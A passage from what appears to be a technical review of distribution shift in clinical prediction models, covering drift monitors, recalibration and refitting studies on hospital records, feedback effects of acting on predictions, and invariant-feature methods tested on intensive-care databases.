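The researchers measured how different each year's inputs were from every other year's and grouped similar years together. Separately, they trained a model on each year's data, tested each model on all 12 years, and grouped the years by how the models performed. Both groupings split the period at around 2014. The main cause was a change in the coding system for diagnoses and procedures, from ICD-9 to ICD-10. Models did best on years that used the same system as their training data, even though the researchers had merged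 the codes into broad categories to make the two systems comparable. The death rate stayed stable, so label shift does not explain the result.

The study reports a statistically significant match between the two groupings in 23 of 24 comparisons, but the test it uses is too lenient. Fisher's exact test assumes that any combination of the 12 years could form a group, but each grouping splits the period into earlier and later years. Suppose the inputs changed after 2014, and performance changed once at a random point for an unrelated reason. The performance change could fall in 11 places, five of which would give a p-value below 0.05, so the chance of a "significant" match would be about 45% instead of 5%.

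The drop in performance across the coding change is convincing without the test. But the coding change is a single event that any hospital would know about in advance. The database's dates are also approximate and can be wrong by a year, which the researchers warn may make the break look sharper than it was. They got the same overall result with three-year groups. The study analysed all 12 years together, so it doesn't show that a change in the inputs appears early enough to serve as a warning.

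### Reproducing the fault on old data

A hospital that knows what has changed can do more than compare distributions. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the same change in the inputs can have two kinds of cause. Its main example is a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them will leave. It may also fall because the software failed to match users with their listening records and entered zeros, even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

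Existing methods usually assume one cause or the other. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport matches new cases to similar old ones and reuses their outcomes, which makes sense if only the recording has changed. The table shows how far each method's estimate of the model's F1 score was from the truth. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted departures that happen with the share of departures that the model predicts.)

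| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

With the wrong assumption, both methods did worse than an engineer who assumed that nothing had changed.

Leest and colleagues combine the two corrections. They keep a set of old cases with known outcomes and use the system's logs to identify which faults are present. For example, if age has gone missing for 60% of new users, they delete age from 60% of the old cases and fill the gaps the way the live system does. Then they reweight the old cases to match the new population, using only features unaffected by the fault. Finally, they run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. To estimate how much repairing a fault would help,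 they repeat the test with that fault left out.

For faults that left data missing in the streaming example, the combined method's accuracy estimates were off by about 3 points on average. Reweighting alone was off by 4.5 points, reproducing the fault alone by 12.3, and assuming no change by 13.5. The combined method was usually the best on the other datasets too, but for loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change gave the best estimate of the F1 score.

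Estimating how much each repair would help may be just as useful. In one simulated week, a failure to match user profiles affected many subscribers, but fixing it would have improved predictions very little. Fixing an incorrect table of payment types would have helped more. An engineer who ranked the faults by how much data they affected would have fixed the less important one first.

The same method could have helped with the chest-pain model. If the laboratory had reported its new troponin test and run it on stored blood samples from patients with known outcomes, the hospital could have measured the model's new error rate immediately.

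But somebody has to identify the fault first. Leest and colleagues inserted the faults themselves and, in most of their experiments, assumed that engineers had identified all of them correctly. When four faults occurred together, the estimates got worse as more of them went unidentified. In a 12-week trial on the streaming data, the method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8. The drop was already in the original data, not one of the simulated faults, and it coincided with a near doubling of the share of subscribers who left. The researchers did not establish its cause.

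### From simulated shifts to real alarms

An advantage of simulations is that researchers know exactly what changed and how much harm it did. Researchers can therefore measure how many cases a monitor needs to detect a given change, and which of two monitors is more sensitive to it. A monitor that misses strong noise in 1,000 images is unlikely to detect a subtle fault in a scanner.

These experiments are much less informative about the failures a hospital will actually face. Researchers usually simulate a shift by altering or reselecting the inputs, so the change appears in the data that a label-free monitor checks. *Failing Loudly* tested ten shifts, all of which left each image's correct label unchanged. Such experiments hardly test concept shift, such as a change in treatment that makes the same patients less likely to die.

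Simulations also can't show what share of alarms will be worth acting on, because that depends on how often harmful shifts happen, and in the benchmark tests every new batch came from a harmful shift. Suppose a hospital checks 50 patients a week with a monitor that detects 74% of harmful shifts and has a 10% false-alarm rate, as D3M did on CIFAR-10.1. If the model fails in 1 week out of 50, then over 500 weeks the monitor will raise about 7 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so 13% of its alarms will be correct. If the model fails in half the weeks, 88% will be correct.

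The true share could be lower, since the 10% rate applies only when nothing has changed, and harmless shifts may set off more alarms. A monitor whose alarms are right 13% of the time could still be useful if the hospital responds by checking the outcomes of a random sample of patients, rather than switching the model off or retraining it. To learn the real figure, a hospital would have to run the monitor in the background for several years, collect outcomes whether or not there was an alarm, and count both missed failures and false alarms.

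## Recalibration tested on years of hospital records

Hospital records are dated, so researchers can test an updating rule on changes that have already happened. They train a model on the earliest records, freeze it, and apply it to the later ones in order. At each step they update a copy of the model, using only outcomes the hospital would have known by then, and compare the copy with the frozen original on the next patients. The shifts in these tests are real, unlike most of those used to test label-free monitors.

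If a model predicts death within 28 days, the hospital can't use a patient's outcome to update it until 28 days after admission. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, included this delay in their test of COVID-19 models and found that ignoring it gave overly optimistic results. Most of the outcomes in these tests became known within about a month, so the results are weaker evidence about models that predict events years ahead.

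### Steady rankings and drifting probabilities

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models of the risk that a patient would develop a kidney injury in hospital. They trained the models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, report that the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. A model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have predicted 24% more cases than occurred. The patients were also getting older and more of them had diabetes, which would tend to push the predicted risks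 up.

The regression models' overestimate grew over the years, while that of the random forest (which averages many decision trees) and the neural network stayed small. The general overestimation accompanied a fall in the rate of kidney injury. The differences between algorithms appeared when the relation between the inputs and the outcome changed.

Later results weaken this as a reason to prefer machine learning to regression. *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison for death within 30 days, with models built on 2006 admissions. According to *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), one of the regressions, which penalized large coefficients, drifted about as little as the random forest. In the COVID-19 data of Levy and colleagues, a boosted decision tree model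 lost nearly as much calibration as two regressions did.

EuroSCORE, a formula that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. The figures below, which Van Calster and colleagues cite, come from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths predicted by EuroSCORE | 5.6% | 7.6% |
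| Deaths observed | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Predicted deaths for each actual death | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The predicted risk of death rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, but fewer died. Better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on patients they would once have turned away. The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so checking only how well the model ranked patients by risk would not have revealed the problem.

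A single correction would not have stayed accurate. Suppose a hospital had fitted an intercept at the start to lower the predicted death rate from 5.6% to the actual 4.1%. If every patient is treated as average, the same intercept would have lowered the final prediction from 7.6% to about 5.6%, still twice the actual death rate. The drift would also have made surgeons' results look better than they were, because by the end of the period a unit with exactly average results had 63% fewer deaths than EuroSCORE predicted.

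The developers of EuroSCORE released a second version in 2012, about 13 years after the first. In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) contrast this with QRISK, a British cardiovascular risk model that its developers update every year. Annual updates limit how long a fault can last, but their timing doesn't depend on when patients or treatments change.

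### Choosing an update and the data for it

A hospital whose model gives wrong probabilities must decide how much of the model to change. Refitting everything can correct more faults than recalibration, but it also fits the noise in a small sample. Vergouwe and colleagues (2017) give an example in which a full revision fitted significantly better than the original model, yet had a calibration slope of 0.86 when they checked it for overfitting, so its probabilities were too extreme. They propose a closed test, which accepts the most complex update only if it fits significantly better than each of the simpler ones. In the same example, the test led to a change in the intercept only.

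The closed test was meant for logistic regression. Davis, Greevy and colleagues devised a test that also works for models without coefficients, such as random forests, in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (2019). It tries each candidate update on repeated random resamples of the recent data, scores the resulting predictions, and recommends the simplest update that does not score clearly worse than the best one. The resampling shows how much the scores vary by chance, so the test is less likely to recommend a complex update when the sample is small.

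The recommendation still depends on how far back the recent data go. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, applied the closed test to predictions of survival after lung transplants from 2010 to 2015. The table counts the recommendations they got with windows of different lengths.

| Recommendation | Newest quarter only | Two quarters | Four quarters | Eight quarters |
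|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 12 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| New intercept | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| New intercept and slope | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Complete refit | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The test usually resulted in no change to the model. But the same model on the same patients needed five refits when the test used a three-month window of data, and none when it used a six-month window. A hospital that fixes the window in advance is therefore partly deciding whether to refit before it has seen any data.

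Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, use the data to choose the window. Their detector maintains a calibration curve that maps each predicted probability to the frequency currently observed at that probability. After each new outcome, it moves the curve slightly in the direction that would have made that outcome more probable. If the model predicts an 8% risk for a patient and the curve gives an observed frequency of 6%, the calibration error for that patient is two percentage points.

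A second algorithm, adaptive windowing, tracks these errors. It keeps a window of recent patients and compares the older part with the newer part at many possible dividing points. If the newer part's average error is higher than chance would explain, the algorithm raises an alarm and drops the older part. It does not raise an alarm when calibration improves. After an alarm, the hospital fits the update to the remaining patients, who all come from after the change.

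### Ten years of surgery

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) ran the detector and the 2019 test together on 1.7 million operations in veterans' hospitals. They trained three random forests on operations from 2013 and followed the models to 2023. The test could leave a model unchanged, correct its intercept, correct its intercept and slope, or fit a more flexible calibration curve, but it could not refit the model.

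| Outcome within 30 days | AUROC in 2013 | Recalibrations in ten years | Calibration after updating | Accuracy after updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.88 | 2 | stable | not restored |
| Pneumonia | 0.85 | 4 | stable | not restored |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.76 | 6 | restored | restored |

Twelve recalibrations in total kept three models calibrated for a decade that included the pandemic. Updating each model every quarter would have taken far more work. Four of the twelve came in 2020 and another four in 2014, the first year of monitoring. The 2014 recalibrations may not all have been responses to drift, because the pneumonia model was already predicting about 8% too many cases on test data from 2013.

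Accuracy is a limited measure here, so the failure to restore it for two of the models is less serious than it sounds. It is the share of patients whose predicted risk was on the correct side of a fixed threshold, which was 3.8% for death. The original model was right for 78% of patients by this measure, whereas predicting that everyone would survive would have been right for 99%. Accuracy can also fall even when the probabilities are correct, as it did in the chest-pain example when older patients arrived. Heart failure and kidney failure both became more common among the veterans, so more of them may have had a real risk above 3.8% and survived. But the test had no option to refit, so the study can't show whether a refitted model would have done better.

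For readmission, recalibration restored accuracy but lowered sensitivity to below its 2013 level. The frozen model had increasingly overestimated the risk as the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. Its higher probabilities probably put more patients above the threshold, including more of those who did return to hospital. Lowering the probabilities moved some patients back below the threshold, both those who returned and those who didn't. A hospital that uses a threshold should therefore reconsider that threshold whenever it recalibrates the model.

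The updates also affected groups of patients unequally. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients, and recalibration improved it for both without closing the gap. Women had only 9% of the operations, so a correction fitted to all patients is based mostly on men's data. The pneumonia model's calibration had worsened for men but stayed stable for women, and updating improved it more for men. A single calibration curve can't fit two groups that have drifted in different directions. Davis and colleagues describe these group differences as exploratory, and some gaps did shrink after updating.

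### Two years of COVID-19

Levy and colleagues tested a simpler rule on COVID-19, whose treatment changed faster than surgery had. They built models of 28-day survival using data from 7,346 patients admitted to hospitals around New York in the first weeks of the pandemic, then followed 25,677 later patients until April 2022. Mortality fell from 23% in the early patients to 11% in the later ones.

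The rule measured calibration on the latest 2,000 patients with known outcomes, repeated the check every 500 patients, and triggered an update whenever the average calibration error was above three percentage points. At the average admission rate, 2,000 patients cover a little under two months. With 11% mortality, they include about 220 deaths, which is enough to estimate an intercept and a slope reasonably well.

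The table compares ways of updating two of the models, a regression-based survival calculator and a set of boosted trees, over all the later patients.

| Update | Calculator: AUROC | Calculator: calibration error | Trees: AUROC | Trees: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.758 | 0.119 | 0.762 | 0.109 |
| Intercept | 0.753 | 0.021 | 0.759 | 0.015 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.755 | 0.016 | 0.759 | 0.016 |
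| Refit with the same inputs | 0.749 | 0.014 | 0.749 | 0.015 |
| Refit with all candidate inputs | 0.758 | 0.019 | 0.736 | 0.017 |

The frozen calculator was off by 12 percentage points on average. Adjusting the intercept alone achieved about 95% of the improvement from adjusting both the intercept and the slope, and refitting hardly improved on either. For the trees, refitting made the ranking slightly worse, perhaps because 2,000 patients are too few for such a flexible model.

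Recalibration appears to lower the AUROC slightly here. A single correction can't change the AUROC, but these figures pool patients from two years, during which the correction changed several times. A patient from 2020 and one from 2022 with the same original score can therefore have different final scores.

Levy and colleagues also tested a regression that adjusts all its coefficients with every batch of patients, whether or not anything seems wrong. Its calibration error was 0.024, compared with 0.015 for a similar regression that got a new intercept and slope only when needed. Jenkins and colleagues favour continuous updating because it shortens the delay in responding to changes. They acknowledge that two patients with identical characteristics could get different risk estimates on different days, and that researchers haven't settled how to validate a constantly changing model. In this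 test, updating only when needed gave better calibration and avoided both problems.

### Whether the drift would have changed decisions

A calibration error matters only if it leads somebody to act differently. Decision curve analysis measures this with the net benefit of acting on a model at a chosen risk threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives)/N − (false positives)/N · t/(1 − t),

where N is the number of patients. A doctor who treats anyone with a risk of 20% or more is in effect accepting four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive costs a quarter of a true positive. Suppose an overestimating model flags 500 of 1,000 patients, 90 of whom would die without treatment. Its net benefit is 90 − 410/4, or about −13 per 1,000, which is worse than treating nobody. If recalibration cuts the flagged patients to 200, including 60 of those who would die, the net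 benefit is 60 − 140/4, or +25.

Those numbers are invented, but Levy and colleagues found the same pattern. Without updates, all their models had a negative net benefit over a wide range of thresholds, so using them would have made decisions worse, even though they ranked patients about as well as the updated models. Updating the models generally made the net benefit positive.

Drift seemed to matter less in two German hospitals. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained separate models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at a community hospital and a specialist heart and diabetes centre, then tracked them until 2021 without updating them. AUROC did not change significantly for any of the six models. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital and slightly for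 sepsis at the heart centre, but net benefit did not differ significantly between years. The researchers, several of whom work for the healthcare software company Dedalus, conclude that the shifts did not affect the models' clinical usefulness.

Staff at the community hospital might have disagreed. The share of patients who would have set off a sepsis alert rose by 45%, from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share who had sepsis stayed at 1.7%. This rise barely affects the net benefit because the alert threshold was a risk of only 2.7%, which gives a false alarm one thirty-sixth of the weight of a true positive. Five more false alarms per 100 patients therefore lower the net benefit by about as much as one missed case of sepsis in 700 patients. The formula is right if a false alarm does that little harm, but it doesn't account for staff who start to ignore alerts.

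The kidney models may have stayed calibrated because Cabanillas Silva and colleagues identified kidney injury from blood tests. They took sepsis and delirium from the diagnosis codes that staff assigned at discharge, and they suspect that changes in coding practice caused the calibration shifts. At the heart centre, recorded delirium had risen in earlier years as staff made more effort to recognise it. Recalibrating to such records would match the model's probabilities to the hospital's coding, which is an improvement only if the new codes more accurately reflect which patients had the condition.

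### When refitting helped

Refitting did not help in the COVID-19 test, but it did in a study of kidney injury at the University of Kansas Medical Center. In *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022) trained boosted trees on patients from 2010 and 2011 and compared them with trees refitted to each year from 2012 to 2017. The refitted model's advantage in AUROC grew roughly linearly over the years, to as much as 0.05. No adjustment that preserves the order of the scores could have produced this gain.

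Refitting required a lot of data. A model refitted on a quarter of a year's records, about 3,300 patients in 2012, predicted kidney injury less well than the old model until 2014. Such a sample contains only about 34 cases of the most severe kidney injuries, which affect about 1% of patients. The refitted model was clearly worse at predicting these in the first three years, and even with a full year's records it only matched the old one.

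Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing between the two by using transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned from one source of data on another. They continue training the old model on the new records, train a second model on the new records alone, and use logistic regression to weight the two models' predictions. The old model can get most of the weight while new data are scarce, and the new model can get more as the hospital changes and records accumulate.

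They report that the combination had the highest AUROC in every year and with every amount of data. The size of its lead is uncertain because their figures conflict. For predicting any kidney injury with a full year's data, they say the refitted model beat the old one every year, but they also say the combination's average lead was 0.04 over the refitted model and only 0.02 over the old one. They did not measure calibration or compare the method with recalibration.

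The test was also easier than real use. The researchers trained on 80% of each year's patients and tested on the other 20% from the same year, so the refitted model's training data included patients admitted after some of the test patients. A hospital in January 2015 would have had records only through 2014. Jenkins and colleagues explain that if an outcome becomes steadily more or less common over a five-year training period, the model is calibrated to the middle of that period. It is then two and a half years out of date when it goes into use, so even a newly refitted model may need a new intercept.

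Differences in the type of shift, the model inputs and the amount of new data plausibly explain the contrast between New York and Kansas. In New York, the main change was that fewer patients died, while the same few inputs, such as age and blood urea nitrogen, still separated high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The Kansas models used 28,306 inputs, including drugs, procedures and diagnosis codes, many of which depend on how a hospital works and keeps its records. They also had over 13,000 new patients a year to learn from, compared with windows of 2,000 in New York.

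A hospital can therefore start by adjusting the intercept when predicted and observed totals differ, and also adjust the slope when the errors differ between high and low scores. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues reserve retraining for models whose performance or clinical usefulness has declined. However, a steady AUROC doesn't quite rule out the need for retraining, because new records may contain information that the old model never used. The hospital can check by fitting a second model to recent data and comparing both models on later patients. If the second model ranks those patients no better than the old one, recalibration is enough.

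### Reactions that old records cannot contain

All these tests assume that patients' outcomes would have been the same whichever version of the model was in use. That is reasonable if nobody acts on the predictions, but hospitals install such models so that people will act on them. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if a model leads to effective treatment of high-risk patients, the treatment will prevent some of the predicted events, and the model's predictions will then look too high.

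Recalibration can make this worse. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk of a complication for each of 100 patients. Doctors treat everyone above 25%, and the treatment prevents a third of the complications, so 20 occur instead of 30. The model appears to have overestimated the risk, so the hospital recalibrates it to 20%. The next 100 such patients fall below the threshold, the doctors don't treat them, and 30 have the complication. The hospital then recalibrates upwards, and the cycle repeats.

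A test on the first 100 patients' records would count the change to 20% as a perfect correction, because those records contain 20 complications whatever the updated model predicts. The COVID-19 data may include some effect of this kind, since Levy and colleagues report that triage, palliative-care and other teams used the survival calculator extensively. To separate the drift in the disease from the effect of the model, the hospital would need to know which patients' doctors saw a prediction and what they did because of it.

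## Invariant-feature methods tested on intensive-care records

A hospital would need to update its model less often if the model relied on relations that stay the same over time. Researchers can test this on dated records by treating each span of years as an environment, training on the earlier spans, and testing on the latest one.

### Years as environments

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a test of invariant-feature methods on MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database. To protect patients' identities, the database places each patient only within a three-year span, so the researchers used those spans as environments: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019. Each environment contains 9,000 to 10,000 adults, with one randomly chosen intensive-care stay per person.

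Neural networks used the hospital records available four hours after a patient entered intensive care to predict four outcomes: death within a week, a stay of more than three further days, invasive ventilation within a day, and sepsis within a week. The inputs were yes-or-no facts about diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions, test results and demographics.

The researchers trained models on patients from 2008 to 2016 and tested them on patients from 2017 to 2019. They compared ordinary training with IRM, GroupDRO and three methods that match features between environments (CORAL, MMD and adversarial training). Features can be matched without outcome labels, so they also tested those three methods for domain adaptation, adding between 100 and 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019.

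Two other models, also trained in the ordinary way, serve as comparisons. One used only data from 2008–2010, as if the hospital had never updated it. Its largest drop in AUROC was 0.090, for sepsis in 2017–2019. The other used patients from 2017–2019, the target years. Ordinary training on all data up to 2016 gave an AUROC up to 0.049 higher than the 2008–2010 model and up to 0.071 lower than the 2017–2019 model. These are the largest differences for any outcome, and the two may come from different outcomes.

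The invariance and adaptation methods performed about as well as ordinary training on the same years. Some were significantly better and others significantly worse, but the differences were small, and adding more unlabelled patients had no meaningful effect. The paper reports AUROC differences from −0.003 to 0.050, but its main text doesn't say which model's score was subtracted from which. It is more likely that the methods gained at most 0.003 and lost up to 0.050, because a gain of 0.050 would match the gain from six extra years of data, which would hardly fit the paper's conclusion that these methods failed to produce more robust models.

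The table shows what the sepsis results would mean for 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if doctors act on any risk above 10%.

| Training data | Test years | Missed cases (of 11) | False alarms (of 89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, with adversarial adaptation | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

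Leaving the oldest model in use would have led to one more missed case and seven more false alarms per 100 patients. Training on newer data more than offset the extra missed case and removed some of the false alarms, while adversarial adaptation brought almost no further improvement. The model trained on the target years missed one more case than the 2008–2016 model, partly because it flagged fewer patients (30 instead of 37). Counts at a single threshold therefore don't show which model ranks patients better.

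### Why the penalties made so little difference

Weak penalties may be part of the explanation, but not all of it, because stronger penalties did not improve the results either. The researchers chose the penalty strength using patients from 2014–2016, and tended to select values so small that they barely affected training. This is unsurprising, because a relation that fails in 2017 still helps a model predict outcomes in 2016.

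The number of environments may matter more. Under the linear theorem on IRM, three environments can rule out at most two spurious features, and a model with this many inputs could easily have more. Successive years at one hospital may also be too alike. If doctors first changed how they treat sepsis in 2017, comparing earlier years could not reveal that the old relation was unstable.

Concept shift, a change in the relation between features and outcome, would be a problem for every method in the comparison. Matching methods can also fail when outcome rates change, but those rates changed only modestly here. Sepsis fell from 12.7% of patients in the first span to 10.6% in the last, and long stays rose from 29.8% to 35.2%. Even for long stays, the lower bound on the combined error of a perfectly matched model is only about five percentage points. Concept shift is therefore a more plausible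 cause, and the hospital's switch to a new diagnosis coding system may have contributed. The researchers did not investigate the cause.

The study did not test monitoring or recalibration, so it doesn't show that either would have worked better. It includes one form of updating, retraining with six more years of data. This improved the ranking of patients, which logistic recalibration cannot do. The model trained on 2017–2019 patients is an ideal, since no hospital could have had it in January 2017.

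### Models pretrained on health records

Several of the same researchers then tried a method that doesn't compare environments. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023), Guo, Steinberg and colleagues pretrained neural networks on patient records from Stanford's hospitals. Each record was a sequence of days with codes for diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures, and the networks learned to predict the next day's codes, which requires no outcome labels. They then froze each network, used it to summarise each patient in 800 numbers, and fitted a logistic regression to those numbers for each outcome. For comparison, they fitted ordinary logistic regressions to yes-or-no inputs for whether each code appeared in a patient's history.

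Both kinds of model were trained on data from 2009–2012 and tested on patients admitted up to 2021. These were hospital inpatients in general, and admission to intensive care was one of the four outcomes. The table gives the loss in AUROC relative to 2009–2012 for three of those outcomes.

| Outcome | Test years | Pretrained | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of a week or more | 2013–2021 | 1.3% | 4.5% |
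| Admission to intensive care | 2017–2021 | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2017–2021 | 7.3% | 4.4% |

The paper's headline figure is an average performance loss of 3% with pretraining and 7% without it after five to nine years. That average appears to leave out readmission, for which the pretrained model's performance fell more. For the other outcomes, including death in hospital, the pretrained model also ranked patients better before and after the shift.

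Calibration was mixed and sometimes worse with pretraining, so a hospital would still have to check the predicted probabilities. Pretraining on more patients, up to 1.8 million, improved the ranking further. But the larger sets also contained more recent records, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more patients from the benefit of newer data. Guo and colleagues suggest that a summary of the whole patient may have a steadier relation to the outcome than individual codes do. They did not compare pretraining with IRM or similar methods.

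### Hospitals as environments

Hospitals can differ in their patients, equipment and treatment habits, so invariance methods might learn more from differences between hospitals than from differences between successive years. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) looked for such differences in eICU, a database from more than 200 American hospitals. They trained models to predict death in hospital using data from patients in the Midwest, West and Northeast, and tested them on patients in the South.

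Ordinary training showed no performance loss to correct, with an AUROC of 0.879 in the South compared with 0.852 for a model trained only on southern patients. Seven other methods, including IRM, V-REx and CORAL, scored between 0.856 and 0.876, and stronger penalties made the results worse. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) similarly found in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* that a single ordinary model trained across eICU hospitals worked well at other hospitals, even compared with a model retrained on local patients.

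Zhang and colleagues therefore created shifts themselves. In one experiment, they selectively discarded patients so that most of the remaining men in the training regions died but few of the women did, and they reversed this pattern in the South. When sex was an input, ordinary training scored 0.652 and no other method exceeded 0.657. When sex was removed, ordinary training scored 0.766 and the best alternative scored 0.782. Removing one input that the researchers knew to be unstable helped far more than any penalty did.

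The invariance methods gained more when the misleading input was stronger. The researchers added a feature that matched the outcome for 90% of patients on average in the training regions but only 10% in the South. Ordinary training fell to 0.305, while the best alternative reached 0.400, which is clearly better but still worse than random ranking and far below the 0.879 of a model that never had the feature. In another experiment, bigger differences between the training regions improved most methods, including ordinary training. This fits the idea that successive years at one hospital are too similar.

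Performance fell noticeably when models were tested on hospitals on a different continent. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) used 311,400 intensive-care stays from four sources: a hospital in Amsterdam, one in Switzerland, MIMIC-IV and eICU. A kidney-injury model trained on the Amsterdam data lost 0.210 in AUROC on the eICU patients. They then trained models on three sources at a time and tested them on the fourth. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the four test sources.

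| Method | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| GroupDRO | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| CORAL | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| V-REx | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

No method consistently beat ordinary training, including two that the table omits. GroupDRO came closest, with significantly better results in 2 of 12 comparisons and significantly worse results in none. V-REx produced the largest single gain, raising the AUROC for kidney injury at the Swiss hospital from 0.683 to 0.754, but it lowered the kidney injury AUROC at all three other sources, by as much as 0.148. V-REx penalizes differences in error between sources, which may suit these data poorly. Kidney injury affected 19% of stays in Amsterdam and 42% in MIMIC-IV, so the unavoidable error probably differed too.

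Pooling data helped more reliably than the invariant-feature methods did. A model trained on three sources often did about as well as the best single-source model, and a developer doesn't know in advance which source will produce the best model. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that three training sources may be too few for the specialised methods to find stable relations. But judging by the eICU results, ordinary training also seems to improve as hospitals are added, because a new hospital is then more likely to resemble one of the old ones. It is unclear whether an invariance penalty would help most at some particular number of hospitals.

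Their results also show why a hospital needs its own outcome data even when a model still ranks patients by risk about as well there. The pooled models often overestimated risk at the new source, although the researchers had already recalibrated them on held-out patients from the training sources. A model's AUROC can also hold steady at a new source where a locally trained model would do better. A sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.749 there and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.824 on MIMIC-IV.

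### Small gains from a larger collection

The best evidence for invariant-feature methods comes from Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), who collected records of 400,000 patients from nine databases in America, Europe and China for *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. Their causal reasoning is that drugs that raise blood pressure do so everywhere, but the link between receiving them and dying varies between hospitals because hospitals differ in how ill patients must be before doctors prescribe them.

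Anchor regression discourages a model from relying on such links by penalising its average error in each database:

minimise Σₑ [ Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + (γ − 1) · nₑ · mₑ² ].

Here the inner sum runs over the nₑ observations in database e, mₑ is the average of yᵢ − f(xᵢ) in that database, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. With γ = 1 the method is ordinary least squares. The penalty is zero when the predictions are right on average in every database, so a large γ favours a model that needs no new intercept at any of the training hospitals. For linear models, the method is proven to protect against shifts that resemble the differences between training databases but are larger, and γ determines how much larger. The researchers also built a boosted-tree version, which has no such guarantee.

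One task was to predict creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, a day ahead. The penalty reduced the boosted trees' squared error by around 1% for four of the nine databases and by around 3% for a Chinese children's hospital. To judge whether such small gains matter, Londschien and colleagues calculated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. For several databases, the best penalty roughly doubled that number. The gains tended to be largest for the databases least like the training data.

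A hospital might not achieve these gains, because they require a good value of γ for the new database. The common method of leaving out one training database at a time usually selected a γ between 1 and 4, which the researchers consider too small for the most unusual databases. The invariant-feature method also helped when they defined environments by diagnosis codes, which violate the theory's assumptions because staff usually assign them at the end of a stay. This makes the method easier to use but leaves some doubt about whether it works for the reason the theory gives.

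Other positive results are harder to interpret. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) reports that its new method beat pooled least squares when predicting heart rates in another database, while anchor regression and GroupDRO did not, but the experiment had only 784 training cases and 67 test cases. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization*, define environments by grouping patients with related diagnoses. They report improvements of up to 12.8% over the strongest competing method in the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure suited to rare outcomes. Lu and Xu (2026), in *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, report a gain of about two points in AUROC. But their environments are racial groups, and they train on one group at a time plus artificial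 patients generated from it, so their method never compares two real environments.

In all four of these papers, researchers tested a new method they had proposed themselves. Studies that only compared existing methods found no consistent advantage over ordinary training. Researchers may tune their own methods more carefully, so this difference is a reason for caution. However, Londschien and colleagues also used far more varied data than the comparison studies.

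### What a few local patients are worth

Londschien and colleagues describe performance at unseen hospitals as rather poor even with the penalty, and they recommend using local data where possible. For the children's hospital, a creatinine model trained on fewer than 100 local patients matched one trained on about 300,000 patients from elsewhere.

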